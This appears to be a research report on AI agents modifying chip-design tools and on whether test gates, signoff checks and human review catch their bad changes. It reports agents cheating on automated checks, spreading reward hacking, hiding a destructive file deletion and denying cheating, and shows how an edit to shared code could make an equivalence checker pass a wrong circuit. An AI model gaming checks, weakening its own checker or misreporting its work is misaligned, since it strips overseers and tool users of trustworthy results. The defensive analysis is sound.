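The Students can't edit the evaluator, which fixes the test design and its starting state, the command sequence, the legality checker, the program that reads the results and the time limit. ReviewDSE rejects a candidate that changes or bypasses any of these, produces an illegal placement or takes more than twice as long as the default tool. The measurements must come from the exact code the Student submitted, not from an older program. The logs must also show that the new code ran, since otherwise it can't have caused an improvement.

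Zheng and colleagues tested nine designs, and the estimated wirelength fell in all of them, by 0.33% to 5.50%, with a mean reduction of 1.78%. Adjusting OpenROAD's ordinary settings in 400 automated trials per design gave a mean reduction of only 0.38%. The chosen versions took 1.34 times as long to run as the default on average, but another selection that gave more weight to running time took 1.11 times as long and still reduced wirelength by 1.68%. These figures use the rectangle estimate, so they aren't directly comparable with AuDoPEDA's results for finished wires.

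ReviewDSE also found a legal placement for each of nine layouts with awkward gaps in the rows where cells sit. For seven of them, neither of the two unmodified methods found one, which makes this gain easier to interpret than a small change in wirelength.

A further experiment shows the risk of checking too early. Detailed placement starts with legalisation, which removes overlaps between cells. Later steps rearrange and mirror the cells to shorten the wires. The researchers made an unusually crowded version of jpeg and chose the legalisation method that looked best immediately after that step. Its estimated wirelength was 14.96% lower than the reference at that point, but 20.96% higher by the end of placement. A check right after legalisation would therefore have approved a change that made the final layout worse. This constructed test isn't part of the 1.78% average.

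Zheng and colleagues therefore judge each candidate by the result at the end of detailed placement, which is still well before the end of chip design. Their evaluator doesn't cover timing, routing congestion, power or signoff, so a later step could undo a gain in the same way. The search also used an average of 2.15 billion tokens per design, most of which the models had already processed and stored. Zheng and colleagues recommend the method mainly for valuable designs and when the ordinary tool fails.

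### Who controlled each gate?

The table lists the checking programs separately from the rules and criteria around them, because agents sometimes influenced the rules even when they could not edit the programs.

| Gate | Who wrote it | Who ran it | Could the agents alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuDoPEDA: build, test, DRC and timing gates | Researchers set the limits, using OpenROAD's own programs | The coding agent | The checking programs were outside the three permitted modules, but the paper doesn't explain the enforcement |
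| AuDoPEDA: acceptance criteria in each plan | The planning model | The coding agent | Yes, a model wrote them for each plan |
| San Diego roadmap: proof of an invariant | The agent wrote the invariant | A fixed proof-checking set-up | The agent chose what to prove |
| Self-Evolved ABC: equivalence check | ABC's developers | The automated loop | Possibly, since one agent's directory contains part of the checker in public ABC |
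| Self-Evolved ABC: rulebase | Researchers at the start | The agents applied it | The planning agent could propose changes |
| SATLUTION: answer and proof checks | Researchers, using an external proof checker | The automated loop | The proof checker was separate from the solver they edited |
| SATLUTION: coding rules | Researchers, then the agents | Automated scripts | Yes, the agents added and tightened rules |
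| ReviewDSE: protected evaluator | Researchers, using OpenROAD's legality checker | The Students, with review by the Teacher | Off limits, and any candidate that changed it faced rejection |

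## Would chip signoff catch a harmful change to the design tool?

Suppose an AI agent makes a bad edit to OpenROAD or ABC, nobody notices before the release, and a design team designs its next chip with the new version. Signoff would probably stop the chip if the edit makes the tool draw illegal shapes or build the wrong circuit. It would probably let through a chip that is merely slower or larger than it should be. It could also pass a faulty chip if the edit affects the program that runs the checks.

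| Bad change to the tool | Would signoff catch it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Illegal geometry**, such as overlapping cells | Usually, through DRC or LVS | The foundry wrote the rules, and separate programs apply them. A fault that no rule covers gets through. |
| **Altered logic**, such as a missing inverter | Only if the team runs an equivalence check | DRC passes because the shapes are legal. LVS passes because the layout matches the faulty netlist. |
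| **Over-optimistic timing** | Often not | The timing program is itself the signoff check, and no later check calculates delays. |
| **Slightly worse results** on some designs | Only if a design then misses a limit | Signoff compares a chip with its limits, not with the chip the old tool would have made. |
| **Crashes or slow runs** on unusual designs | No, but the user notices | The tool stops or drags on before there is a layout to check. |
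| **Code nobody can maintain** | No | Signoff examines layouts and netlists, never the tool's source code. |

A deliberately harmful change would face the same checks, but its author could aim for a fault that they don't cover.

### Wrong circuits from runs that seem to succeed

Altered logic is a realistic danger, because researchers keep finding bugs in human-written synthesis tools that change what a design does. In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Yosys and two commercial tools, Vivado and Quartus. Their method takes a small Verilog program and finds code that has no effect on the output, such as a branch whose condition is never true. It then deletes that code or adds more in the same place. The new program should behave exactly like the old one, so if the synthesised versions give different outputs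 for the same inputs, the synthesis tool has probably made a mistake.

In five months they reported 15 bugs: three crashes, one endless loop and 11 that they classed as mismatches, where the synthesised circuit behaves differently from the design. The developers confirmed nine of the 15 as new and four as already known, and were still investigating the other two, both mismatches. The paper elsewhere describes a third mismatch as a crash, so the firm number of mismatches is closer to eight. Even so, at least half of the bugs gave wrong results instead of stopping the tool.

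These bugs can also be very rare. In one week of testing a single version of Yosys, Zhang and colleagues generated 120,080 test programs and found one bug. An older testing method generated 100,764 in the same time and found none. The agents' edits to OpenROAD and ABC were tested on far fewer circuits, so a similar bug could easily have passed their tests.

Other projects have found similar faults. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) reports 16 bugs, some causing crashes and others producing wrong circuits. Earlier methods had missed four of the 16. *SynFuzz* (2025) compares a design with its netlist directly, by simulating both with the same inputs.

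Crashes are much easier to find. *Bottom-Up Generation of Verilog Designs for Testing EDA Tools* (2025) describes ChiGen, a program that writes random designs. The paper reports 754 crashes from running 3,000 of these designs through a version of Yosys compiled with a memory-error detector. Many of the crashes probably have the same few causes, since three other generators produced almost the same number. Cadence has also used ChiGen to test Jasper, its commercial verification program, but keeps the results secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the commercial checkers are more reliable than the open-source ones.

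### The case for relying on later checks

The strongest argument for discounting these bug counts is that most tool errors do no harm, because every team checks its own design again before tape-out. ISO 26262 exempts some tools from qualification on similar grounds, if a later step would catch their mistakes.

The reply is very strong for altered logic. An equivalence check on the finished design covers every input to that design, so it doesn't matter how rare the tool's bug is. If only one design in 120,000 triggers the bug, the check will fail on that design and pass on the others, whose netlists are correct. No amount of testing before the tool's release could give the team the same assurance about its own chip. The reply is also strong for illegal geometry, because DRC examines all the shapes in the layout, whichever program drew them.

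But the team has to run the right check. OpenLane's equivalence step is off by default, and a team that leaves it off may rely on simulation of the RTL. That simulation happens before synthesis, so it can't reveal errors that synthesis adds. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026), a case study of an encryption circuit, reports that synthesis misinterpreted, without warning, RTL that had simulated without errors. It also reports that each kind of test caught faults that the others missed. Running several checks can therefore give good protection, but skipping any one of them may let through faults that the others don't catch.

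Signoff can't be relied on to catch a harmful change that affects timing. On the first SkyWater shuttle, OpenLane reported success, and the teams had no later check that would have contradicted it.

### Slower chips can still pass

Signoff limits leave room for a tool to get worse. In the slowest corner, the AES block had 0.965 ns of setup slack on a 25 ns clock period. A bad edit to the placement code could add 0.9 ns, or 3.6% of the clock period, to the block's slowest path, and the block would still pass. The voltage-drop check is even less sensitive. The block lost 0.05% of its supply voltage, and the strictest usual limit is 2%, so the current could rise about fortyfold before the block failed this check.

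Small losses can also add up. Suppose each of ten successive releases makes the wires in one kind of chip 0.5% longer. Most people would ignore the difference between one release and the next, but after ten releases the wires would be about 5% longer. Signoff would never compare the final layout with one from the original tool.

Signoff does catch some worse chips, because even a small slowdown will make a design with almost no slack fail timing. The timing report shows which path is too slow but doesn't trace the slowdown to a version of the tool, so the engineers would probably redesign the path or lower the clock speed, and the bad edit would stay in the tool.

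Unmaintainable code can cause trouble even later, when somebody has to repair it or build on it. Yu and Ren report that their agents generated 87,749 lines of C, and that the new code closely matched ABC's formatting, naming and comments. This makes the code easier to read, but a maintainer also needs to know why a heuristic uses a particular threshold and what would break if someone changed it. The tool's output can be perfect today even if nobody can answer those questions.

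### Every user pays for a late catch

A test in the tool's own project could catch a bad edit once, before anyone installs it. If signoff catches it instead, each affected team has spent time on a layout that it must repair or rebuild.

Correcting the package that caused the OpenLane timing fault did not correct the layouts people had already made with it, so the work spread to users. Efabless told them to run a timing check, look for positive slack, and, if they found a problem, correct and rerun their projects before the deadline. It offered "best effort" help in a chat channel. If checking and correcting took each of 40 teams just one day, the total would be 40 working days. Teams whose chips had already gone to the factory couldn't repair them.

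Users also have to recognize that the tool caused the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a synthesis bug makes a chip misbehave, engineers may look for the mistake in their own design. Wrong diagnoses are fairly common even without a tool bug. In the encryption case study, the developer and an AI model blamed the RTL for a wrong secret key on the chip, until two simulations showed that the host computer had cut the key short.

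Catching a fault late still costs much less than a respin. The first team to identify the fault can warn everyone else, and teams that have frozen an older version of the tool are unaffected. But the people who accept a bad edit into a shared tool bear little of the cost, so they have less reason to test it thoroughly than their users would like.

### When the checker is part of the changed tool

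Rechecking every design helps only if the bad edit hasn't also changed the checker. Self-Evolved ABC is a good test case because its equivalence check uses ABC's own commands.

The agents' three directories were `src/opt/flowtune`, `src/map/mapper` and `src/base/abci`. In a public copy of ABC, `src/base/abci` contains *abc.c* (Mishchenko, 2005), which defines both checking commands, `cec` and `dsat`. It also contains *abcVerify.c* (Mishchenko, 2005), which has the routines that `cec` calls and the line that prints "Networks are equivalent". These routines also use code from other directories. A dedicated equivalence-checking package, which includes *cecCec.c* (Mishchenko, 2005), is in `src/proof/cec`, outside the agents' directories.

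So one agent's directory included the commands that judged its work. That agent may have had an ordinary reason to open the file containing them, *abc.c*, because it is ABC's main command file and the agents added new commands to the program. Yu and Ren report no edit to the checker, and their customised copy of ABC may be arranged differently from the public one.

An agent could accidentally weaken the check without changing the checking commands, because the optimiser and the checker share other code. According to *ABC(1)*, the program's manual page, ABC deliberately uses the same circuit representation for synthesis and verification. One shared operation is structural hashing, which merges gates with the same inputs and function.

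Suppose a circuit has two outputs, "a and b" and "a and not b". An edit to the hashing code makes it ignore the "not", so it treats the two gates as identical. The optimiser then removes the second gate and connects both outputs to the first. For a = 1 and b = 0, the second output should be 1, but it is now 0.

`cec` compares the circuits by building a combined circuit from the original and the optimised version, then applying structural hashing to it. The faulty code merges the same two gates in the original too, which removes the difference between the circuits. *abcVerify.c* has a shortcut for circuits that already match at this point, so `cec` would report that they are equivalent without running the solver. An unmodified copy of ABC would keep the gates separate and find the error.

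The loop also has to interpret the checker's result correctly. In the public code, `cec` returns the same status code whether the circuits match, differ or remain undecided, so a script has to read the printed message. "Undecided" means the solver reached a limit before it found a proof or a counterexample. Yu and Ren don't explain how they treat an undecided result.

One optional mode of `cec`, which splits the circuit into parts, also appears to have a bug. If a part differs in a way that hashing alone can detect, the code prints that the networks are not equivalent and leaves the loop, but doesn't record the failure. It can then also print "Networks are equivalent". A script that searched only for the second message would accept a wrong circuit. Yu and Ren don't report using this mode, so there is no reason to think the bug affected their results. But it shows that a checker can contain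 an ordinary bug for a long time, and according to the notes in a copy of UC Berkeley's *ABC*, "there is no comprehensive regression test".

Avoiding most of this risk would take little computing time. The modified program could write its netlist to a file, and an unmodified copy of ABC, stored where the agents can't edit it, could compare that netlist with the original. In the example that accompanies the ABC source code, optimising a circuit took 0.18 seconds and checking it took 0.41 seconds. The unmodified copy would still have any bugs that ABC had before the agents started, but their edits could not add new ones.

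### Separate programs for the same design

The checks on the AES block differ in how much they share with the tools that built it. Magic and KLayout, which ran DRC, and Netgen, which ran the LVS comparison, are separate programs from OpenROAD. An agent could rewrite OpenROAD's entire router without changing how Magic or KLayout measures the gap between two wires. Magic and KLayout could still share an error in SkyWater's rules, or both lack a rule.

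Timing is different because Silicon Sprint ran both wire extraction and the final timing analysis as OpenROAD steps. OpenROAD therefore drew the wires, estimated their resistance and capacitance, and calculated whether signals would arrive in time. An edit to the extraction code that made the capacitances too small could make every path look faster than it is. If the same values also guided timing repair, OpenROAD would leave slow paths unrepaired and then report that they had passed. Ghose and colleagues kept their agent from editing the timing program, but a change elsewhere in OpenROAD could still affect the data that program receives.

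The tutorial's equivalence checker and synthesis tool both come from the Yosys project. If they use the same code to read Verilog, and that code misinterprets a line of RTL, the checker may compare the netlist with the same incorrect interpretation of the RTL and find no difference.

Separate programs have bugs too. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) reports 16 bugs, 15 of them previously unknown, in Verilog simulators, the programs teams use to test their RTL. Some simulators accepted code they should have rejected, and others calculated wrong values without warning. In one case, a variable that should copy an input only once, at the start, ended up with the wrong value. The researchers confirmed each bug by comparing the simulator with at least two others.

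Comparing programs can also expose a check that has been passing for the wrong reason. *Power-Aware Simulation and Formal Equivalence for Unmodified SystemC and SystemVerilog RTL* (2026) concerns chips that switch off some blocks to save power. Engineers list the signals that must hold a safe value while a block is off, and a simulator called systemc-lp tests whether the design behaves correctly. When the researchers ran two other tools on files that had already passed the initial systemc-lp tests, they found three bugs in systemc-lp and six problems in the design, its power file and its firmware.

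One of the other tools reported that some signals had no protection. The engineers had listed them under the wrong names, and both of the other tools accepted the corrected names. But systemc-lp did not recognise the corrected names, and it silently ignored any name it couldn't find. A team that relied on systemc-lp alone could have received a pass without learning that the simulator had skipped a signal they had listed for protection.

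## What happens when an agent can keep trying until it passes?

Even a gate that an agent can't edit will sometimes accept a bad change, because its tests cover only some circuits and its measurements contain noise. With a few human submissions a month, this may happen so rarely that nobody notices. But an agent can submit thousands of changes, and one false pass is enough to put a bad change into the tool.

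Searches of this size are already normal in chip design. In *METRICS2.1 and Flow Tuning in the IEEE CEDA Robust Design Flow*, Jung, Kahng and colleagues ran the complete OpenROAD flow 1,000 times for each goal, such as low power for one circuit. Their program changed only the tool's settings, but an agent could try as many changes to the tool's code.

### The chance of at least one false pass

Suppose the gate accepts any one bad change with probability *a*. If an agent submits *N* bad changes and the results are independent, the gate rejects all of them with probability (1 − *a*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*.

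Suppose the gate wrongly accepts one bad change in 1,000, so *a* is 0.1%. If an agent submits 1,000 bad changes, the chance that the gate rejects them all is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one false pass is about 63%.

| Bad changes submitted | Chance of a false pass if *a* = 0.1% | Chance of a false pass if *a* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
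| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

To keep the risk at 1% over 1,000 attempts, the gate could wrongly accept only about one bad change in 100,000. Its builders would find it hard to show that it is this good. Even if they tested it on 3,000 changes they knew to be bad and it rejected them all, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it wrongly accepts fewer than about one bad change in 1,000.

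### How many of the accepted changes are bad?

A maintainer may care more about what fraction of accepted changes are bad, which depends on the quality of the submissions as well as on the gate.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 changes, and 1% of them are good. The gate passes 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. It therefore accepts 90 of the 100 good changes and 99 of the 9,900 bad ones. About 52% of the accepted changes (99 of 189) are bad.

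Now suppose the same gate receives 10,000 changes from experienced engineers, and half the changes are good. It accepts 4,500 good changes and 50 bad ones, so only 1.1% of the accepted changes are bad. A gate that worked well for years could therefore let through mostly bad changes once agents start submitting to it.

More attempts of the same quality don't change the share of accepted changes that are bad. If the agent submitted 100,000 changes, that share would still be 52%, but the gate would accept 990 bad changes. If a stricter gate passed only 0.1% of bad changes, the share would fall to about 10%.

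### When attempts aren't independent

The formula for the chance of a false pass assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of falsely passing. Real searches don't meet these assumptions, so the actual chance can be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

Agents often try nearly the same thing many times. If a gate always gives the same result for the same diff, submitting that diff again adds no risk. If 1,000 attempts amount to only 50 different ideas, and *a* is 0.1%, the chance of a false pass is about 5%, compared with 63% if all 1,000 were different.

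But agents also use the results of earlier attempts. AuDoPEDA feeds failed attempts back to its planner, which is sensible but also gives the model information about the gate. Suppose this feedback raises *a* from 0.1% in the first 500 attempts to 0.5% in the next 500. The chance of at least one false pass across all 1,000 attempts is then 95%.

Cheating on a task to pass an automated check, known as reward hacking, can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

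After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of earlier work, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid did not test agents that edit chip tools, but several systems that use such agents also share results among them. In those systems, a gate that blocks a cheat but leaves it in the shared record may make the next cheat more likely.

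### Noise in chip design tools

Another problem is that small, irrelevant changes to the input can alter the measured wire length and speed. In 2002, Kahng and Mantik renamed the parts of a circuit without changing the circuit itself, and the wire length varied by up to 7%.

In *Revisiting Inherent Noise Floors for Interconnect Prediction*, Chan, Kahng and Woo (2020) repeated the work with two newer commercial placement and routing tools and a 14-nanometre process. The licences did not allow them to name the tools, so the table labels the tools A and B.

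| Change to the input | Circuit | Variation in wire length |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of the netlist in a different order | AES | Up to 7% in tool A, 2.5% in tool B |
| Cells or nets renamed | AES | None in tool A, up to 2.5% in tool B |
| Layout mirrored, with all large blocks fixed | SweRV_wrapper | 0.6% in tool A, 3.6% in tool B |
| A small reserved area moved by 6 to 18 micrometres | SweRV_wrapper | From 3% shorter to 11.5% longer in tool A |

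Timing was noisy too. With a target clock period of 500 picoseconds for SweRV_wrapper, tool A produced a layout that could run at a period of 704 picoseconds. When the researchers shortened the target by one picosecond, the new layout needed 764 picoseconds, which is 8.5% longer. Even in five identical runs of tool B on a JPEG circuit, the worst slack ranged from −36 to −61 picoseconds.

These figures are for commercial tools from 2020, and OpenROAD's noise today may be larger or smaller. Jung and colleagues, who used OpenROAD, addressed this problem by adding random noise to the power and speed measurements in their search, so that the search would not rely too much on any one result.

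### Can a gain of 1% or 2% be told from noise?

It takes a few dozen runs, rather than one, to tell whether a diff shortens the wires by 1%. If the wire lengths follow a bell curve, a spread of 7% over 100 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4%. The difference between one run of the old tool and one run of the new tool then has a standard deviation of about 2%, so a diff that does nothing would appear to shorten the wires by at least 1% about three times in ten.

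Averaging 25 runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.4%. A diff with no effect would then show a gain of 1% or more in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons. A 2% gain would be as convincing with about six runs of each version. If the tool always gives the same output for the same input, each run needs a slightly different input, such as a netlist with its lines reordered.

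The noise does more damage when an agent picks the best of many results. Suppose it tries 1,000 diffs that have no effect and runs each once. The luckiest will probably appear to shorten wires by about 4.5%, which is more than AuDoPEDA's average gain. Fresh runs of that diff, made after the agent has chosen it, would show that the gain was luck.

AuDoPEDA's wirelength diff shortened the wires in ten of twelve designs, by about 2.1% on average. If the diff did nothing and the designs were independent, ten or more would improve by luck only about 2% of the time, so the average gain is probably real. The 0.60% reduction for ibex in SkyWater's process and the 0.52% increase for the same circuit in ASAP7 each mean little on their own.

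This argument works only if the agent settled on the diff before it saw these twelve results. If it had tried 50 useless diffs on the same designs and picked the best, there would be about a 62% chance that the best one improved ten or more of them. The designs also overlap, since aes, ibex and jpeg each appear in more than one process.

A team that needs only one good layout can use a lucky result. Chan and colleagues suggest running the tool on a design and on its mirror image, then keeping the better layout. Lucky results are also acceptable for ReviewDSE, which adapts the placement code to one design at a time. Luck probably doesn't explain most of its gain, because the 400 trials of ordinary settings also provided many chances for a lucky result and gained far less. But a change to a shared tool has to work on other people's designs, and a lucky gain on one design won't carry over to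 them.

### Better on the test designs, worse elsewhere

Repeated runs can show that a change helps on the designs tested, but not that it helps on others. An agent that keeps whatever improves its test designs may end up with code that suits the peculiarities of those designs, a problem that machine learning researchers call overfitting.

Testing on designs the agent has never seen gives better evidence. SATLUTION passed such a test, but Yu and Ren describe none for Self-Evolved ABC, so part of its gain may come from overfitting. Unseen designs lose their value if the agent gets a score on them after every attempt, because it can then choose changes that suit them.

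A search can also exploit whatever the score leaves out or counts too little. Jung and colleagues combined speed, power and area into one score and varied their weights. For the jpeg circuit in SkyWater's process, a search that emphasised speed shortened the clock period by 22% but raised power by 49%. A search that emphasised area made the layout 78% smaller but lengthened the clock period by 31%. These trade-offs followed from the weights the researchers chose, and all of these layouts passed DRC. A gate that checked only DRC and the favoured measurement would have accepted them.

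Ghose and colleagues similarly warn in their July 2026 roadmap that agents may learn "superficial strategies", such as relaxing a constraint or worsening something that nobody measures. They recommend that a design meet all hard requirements, such as DRC and LVS, before any improvement in quality counts.

### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

Tests of AI agents in other fields show that this risk is real but varies widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

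Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scoring program. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of compiled software. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent would have passed a check that measured only free disk space.

Even the lowest rate matters when there are many attempts. At 0.8%, an agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 runs, and at 62.8%, about 628 times. These rates may not apply to chip tools, and a good gate would catch some cheats. But choosing a different model could cut the number of cheats that reach the gate almost 80-fold.

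In other tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to Constantin's July report, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most would not admit it when asked. AISI used another language model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and regards its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases.

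*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) provides a real counterpart to the invented 52% above. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. A warning that cheating would mean automatic failure, along with a list of forbidden behaviour, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but anti-cheating instructions made four of the models cheat more. Written rules like those in Self-Evolved ABC may therefore help, but they can't replace a check that the agent can't get around.

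### Agents on complete chip flows

Chip design agents also fail simply by not finishing the job. For *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents use commercial tools to take PicoRV32, a small processor, from RTL to layout. They compared three agent designs and four language models under two timing targets.

Instructions about chip design helped the agents understand individual steps but did not ensure they completed the whole flow. Many failures in the physical steps came from commands that work only in certain versions or modes of a tool. Agents that made similar progress on the design also differed by a factor of up to 141 on a measure of cost efficiency. Deng and colleagues draw lessons about incomplete work and cost, not about how often an agent falsely reports success. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), a set of 353 layout tasks, also found a substantial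 gap between 11 models' understanding of chip layout and their ability to use the tools.

Ghose and colleagues point out that a flow can also finish but produce a layout that is useless because it misses its timing target or fails DRC or LVS. An agent that treats the end of the flow as success would then falsely report success, much as OpenLane did on the first SkyWater shuttle.

*CLOSER-Bench* (2026) guards against false success with hidden tests and an untouched copy of the timing analysis. In one task, an agent repaired two of a design's three separate faults. A visible test that covered only those two would have passed. Another task rewards agents for writing tests that run more lines of a design's code. A test can run every line without checking whether any result is right, and the paper lists this task as needing a stronger measure, such as proofs or deliberately planted faults.

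### Proofs don't weaken with repetition

The risk in all of these calculations disappears if a gate accepts only what it can prove correct. Then *a* is zero, so 1 − (1 − *a*)^*N* is zero for any *N*. A sound equivalence checker would reject every wrong netlist, even if an agent submitted a million of them.

Equivalence checking comes closest to this ideal. The checker has to be correct, though, and an agent might stumble on a bug in it during a long search. The false proof that exploited a bug in Lean's official kernel shows that such bugs exist even in programs experts have examined closely. The gate must also treat "undecided" as a failure, or an agent could get a wrong netlist through by making it too complicated to check.

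Each proof also covers only one netlist. Suppose an agent's edit makes ABC produce a wrong netlist for one circuit in 10,000. The edit has a 99% chance of passing equivalence checks on 100 randomly chosen circuits. So *a* is far from zero for a gate on edits to the tool, even though every proof is sound.

DRC and LVS also come fairly close. They examine the whole layout, and the same bad layout fails every time. But DRC can't enforce a rule that nobody has written, and an agent that tries many unusual shapes is more likely to find a gap in the rules than an engineer who draws familiar ones. LVS has a similar weakness wherever it is set to ignore something.

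Timing analysis is further from a proof. It covers every path the team hasn't excluded, but it relies on estimated delays. If the estimates are slightly too low for some layouts and slightly too high for others, an agent looking for the most slack will tend to pick layouts whose estimates are too low. The more layouts the agent tries, the larger this error is likely to be in the one it picks.

Simulation offers the least protection, because it covers only the inputs that somebody chose. In *ChipArc* (2026), AI models wrote and improved an encryption circuit, and simulation tests compared every answer with the correct one, bit by bit. A further check found a bug that they had missed. If a new start signal arrived at the wrong moment and lasted only one clock tick, the circuit ignored it and kept signalling that it was done.

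None of these checks can prove that a new version of a tool is better than the old one. An optimiser that returned every netlist unchanged would pass every equivalence check but improve nothing. Quality still has to be measured, and those measurements are subject to noise and overfitting. However, if the correctness checks are sound and users run them on their own designs, a false pass on quality will make their chips slower, larger or less power-efficient, but won't make them compute the wrong answer.

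## What does human review of machine-written changes catch?

Human reviewers find faults that automated tests miss, and they reject working code that doesn't fit the project. But they are inconsistent, overlook subtle mistakes, and can't keep up with the amount of code agents now write. Spot review, which means reading only a sample of the changes, stops few harmful ones, though it can show roughly how common they are and which faults a gate has missed.

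### Half of the changes that passed the tests

The clearest comparison of automated tests with human judgement is METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected AI-written fixes for 95 reported problems in three open-source Python projects. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to decide whether each fix works. Four maintainers of these projects reviewed 296 of the AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, along with 47 fixes written by people. METR did not tell the maintainers which fixes were AI-written.

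The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them years earlier. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score. On that scale, the maintainers would have merged about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The unadjusted share is between a third and a half.

All of the rejected fixes had passed the tests, so a gate built only from those tests would have accepted them. Some were verbose or ignored the project's coding standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the reported problem.

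The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their code after feedback. Newer models would probably do better than the most recent one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Self-Evolved ABC uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 too, so a maintainer might well have rejected some of the edits that its equivalence check accepted.

The 68% figure also shows how much a verdict can depend on who is reviewing, since the maintainers rejected nearly one in three changes that their own projects had once accepted. Most of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being ready.

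### Rejection doesn't always mean a fault

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. The 16.2% of agents' pull requests that were not accepted is not a measure of the faults reviewers caught.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 353 rejected pull requests from agents. Of these, 126 (35.7%) showed evidence of a technical failure, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the code didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected for process reasons, for example because someone had already submitted the same change or the discussion had gone quiet. The other 117 had too little evidence to tell why they were rejected.

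Reviewers also left no clear feedback on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026). Even researchers who read the whole record can disagree about why a pull request was rejected. Two people who labelled rejected pull requests for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reached only moderate agreement in their first round.

### Faults that get past reviewers

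The faults reviewers miss are harder to measure because they are discovered only if they later cause trouble. Researchers therefore look at what happens to code after a project merges it.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 26,283 merged pull requests, each followed for 90 days. Projects reverted, or undid, changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often as human changes. The revert rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

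Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a less favourable pattern in 182 projects. Agents' code needed about as much maintenance overall as people's code, but more of it consisted of corrections, and the agents introduced more security weaknesses. The two results are compatible, since a team can repair a fault without reverting the whole change. They also found that agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance for every ten-percentage-point increase in a project's share of unreviewed changes. This suggests that review helps, although projects that skip it may be careless in other ways.

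A 90-day window would miss many faults in a chip tool. If a bad edit affects timing analysis, the first sign may be a chip that fails in the laboratory many months later.

Many reviewers report that subtle faults have become more common. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked about subtly incorrect code, 40% said they saw it more often than before AI tools, and 26% said less often. One developer described an AI-written change that fixed its intended problem but would have damaged the way people view their mail in about 99% of cases. The team noticed the fault only after merging the change. About 9% of the people invited took part, and those with the heaviest review loads may have been the most eager to answer.

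Skilled engineers missed all of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai. The company now has Claude review all proposed code changes. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic went back over those bugs and found that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

### More code than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company through a surge in AI-written code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

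The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The doubled workload makes it less likely that comments fell because engineers read the code carefully and had nothing to say.

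The company filled the gap with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. Reverts did not become more common. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that many defects do not lead to reverts and that reverts are a weak measure of how easy the code is to maintain.

Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey describe the same pressure. Of those asked, 47% said that at least half the time they had to review changes that were too large, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Developers also said, by almost two to one, that authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common rather than rarer.

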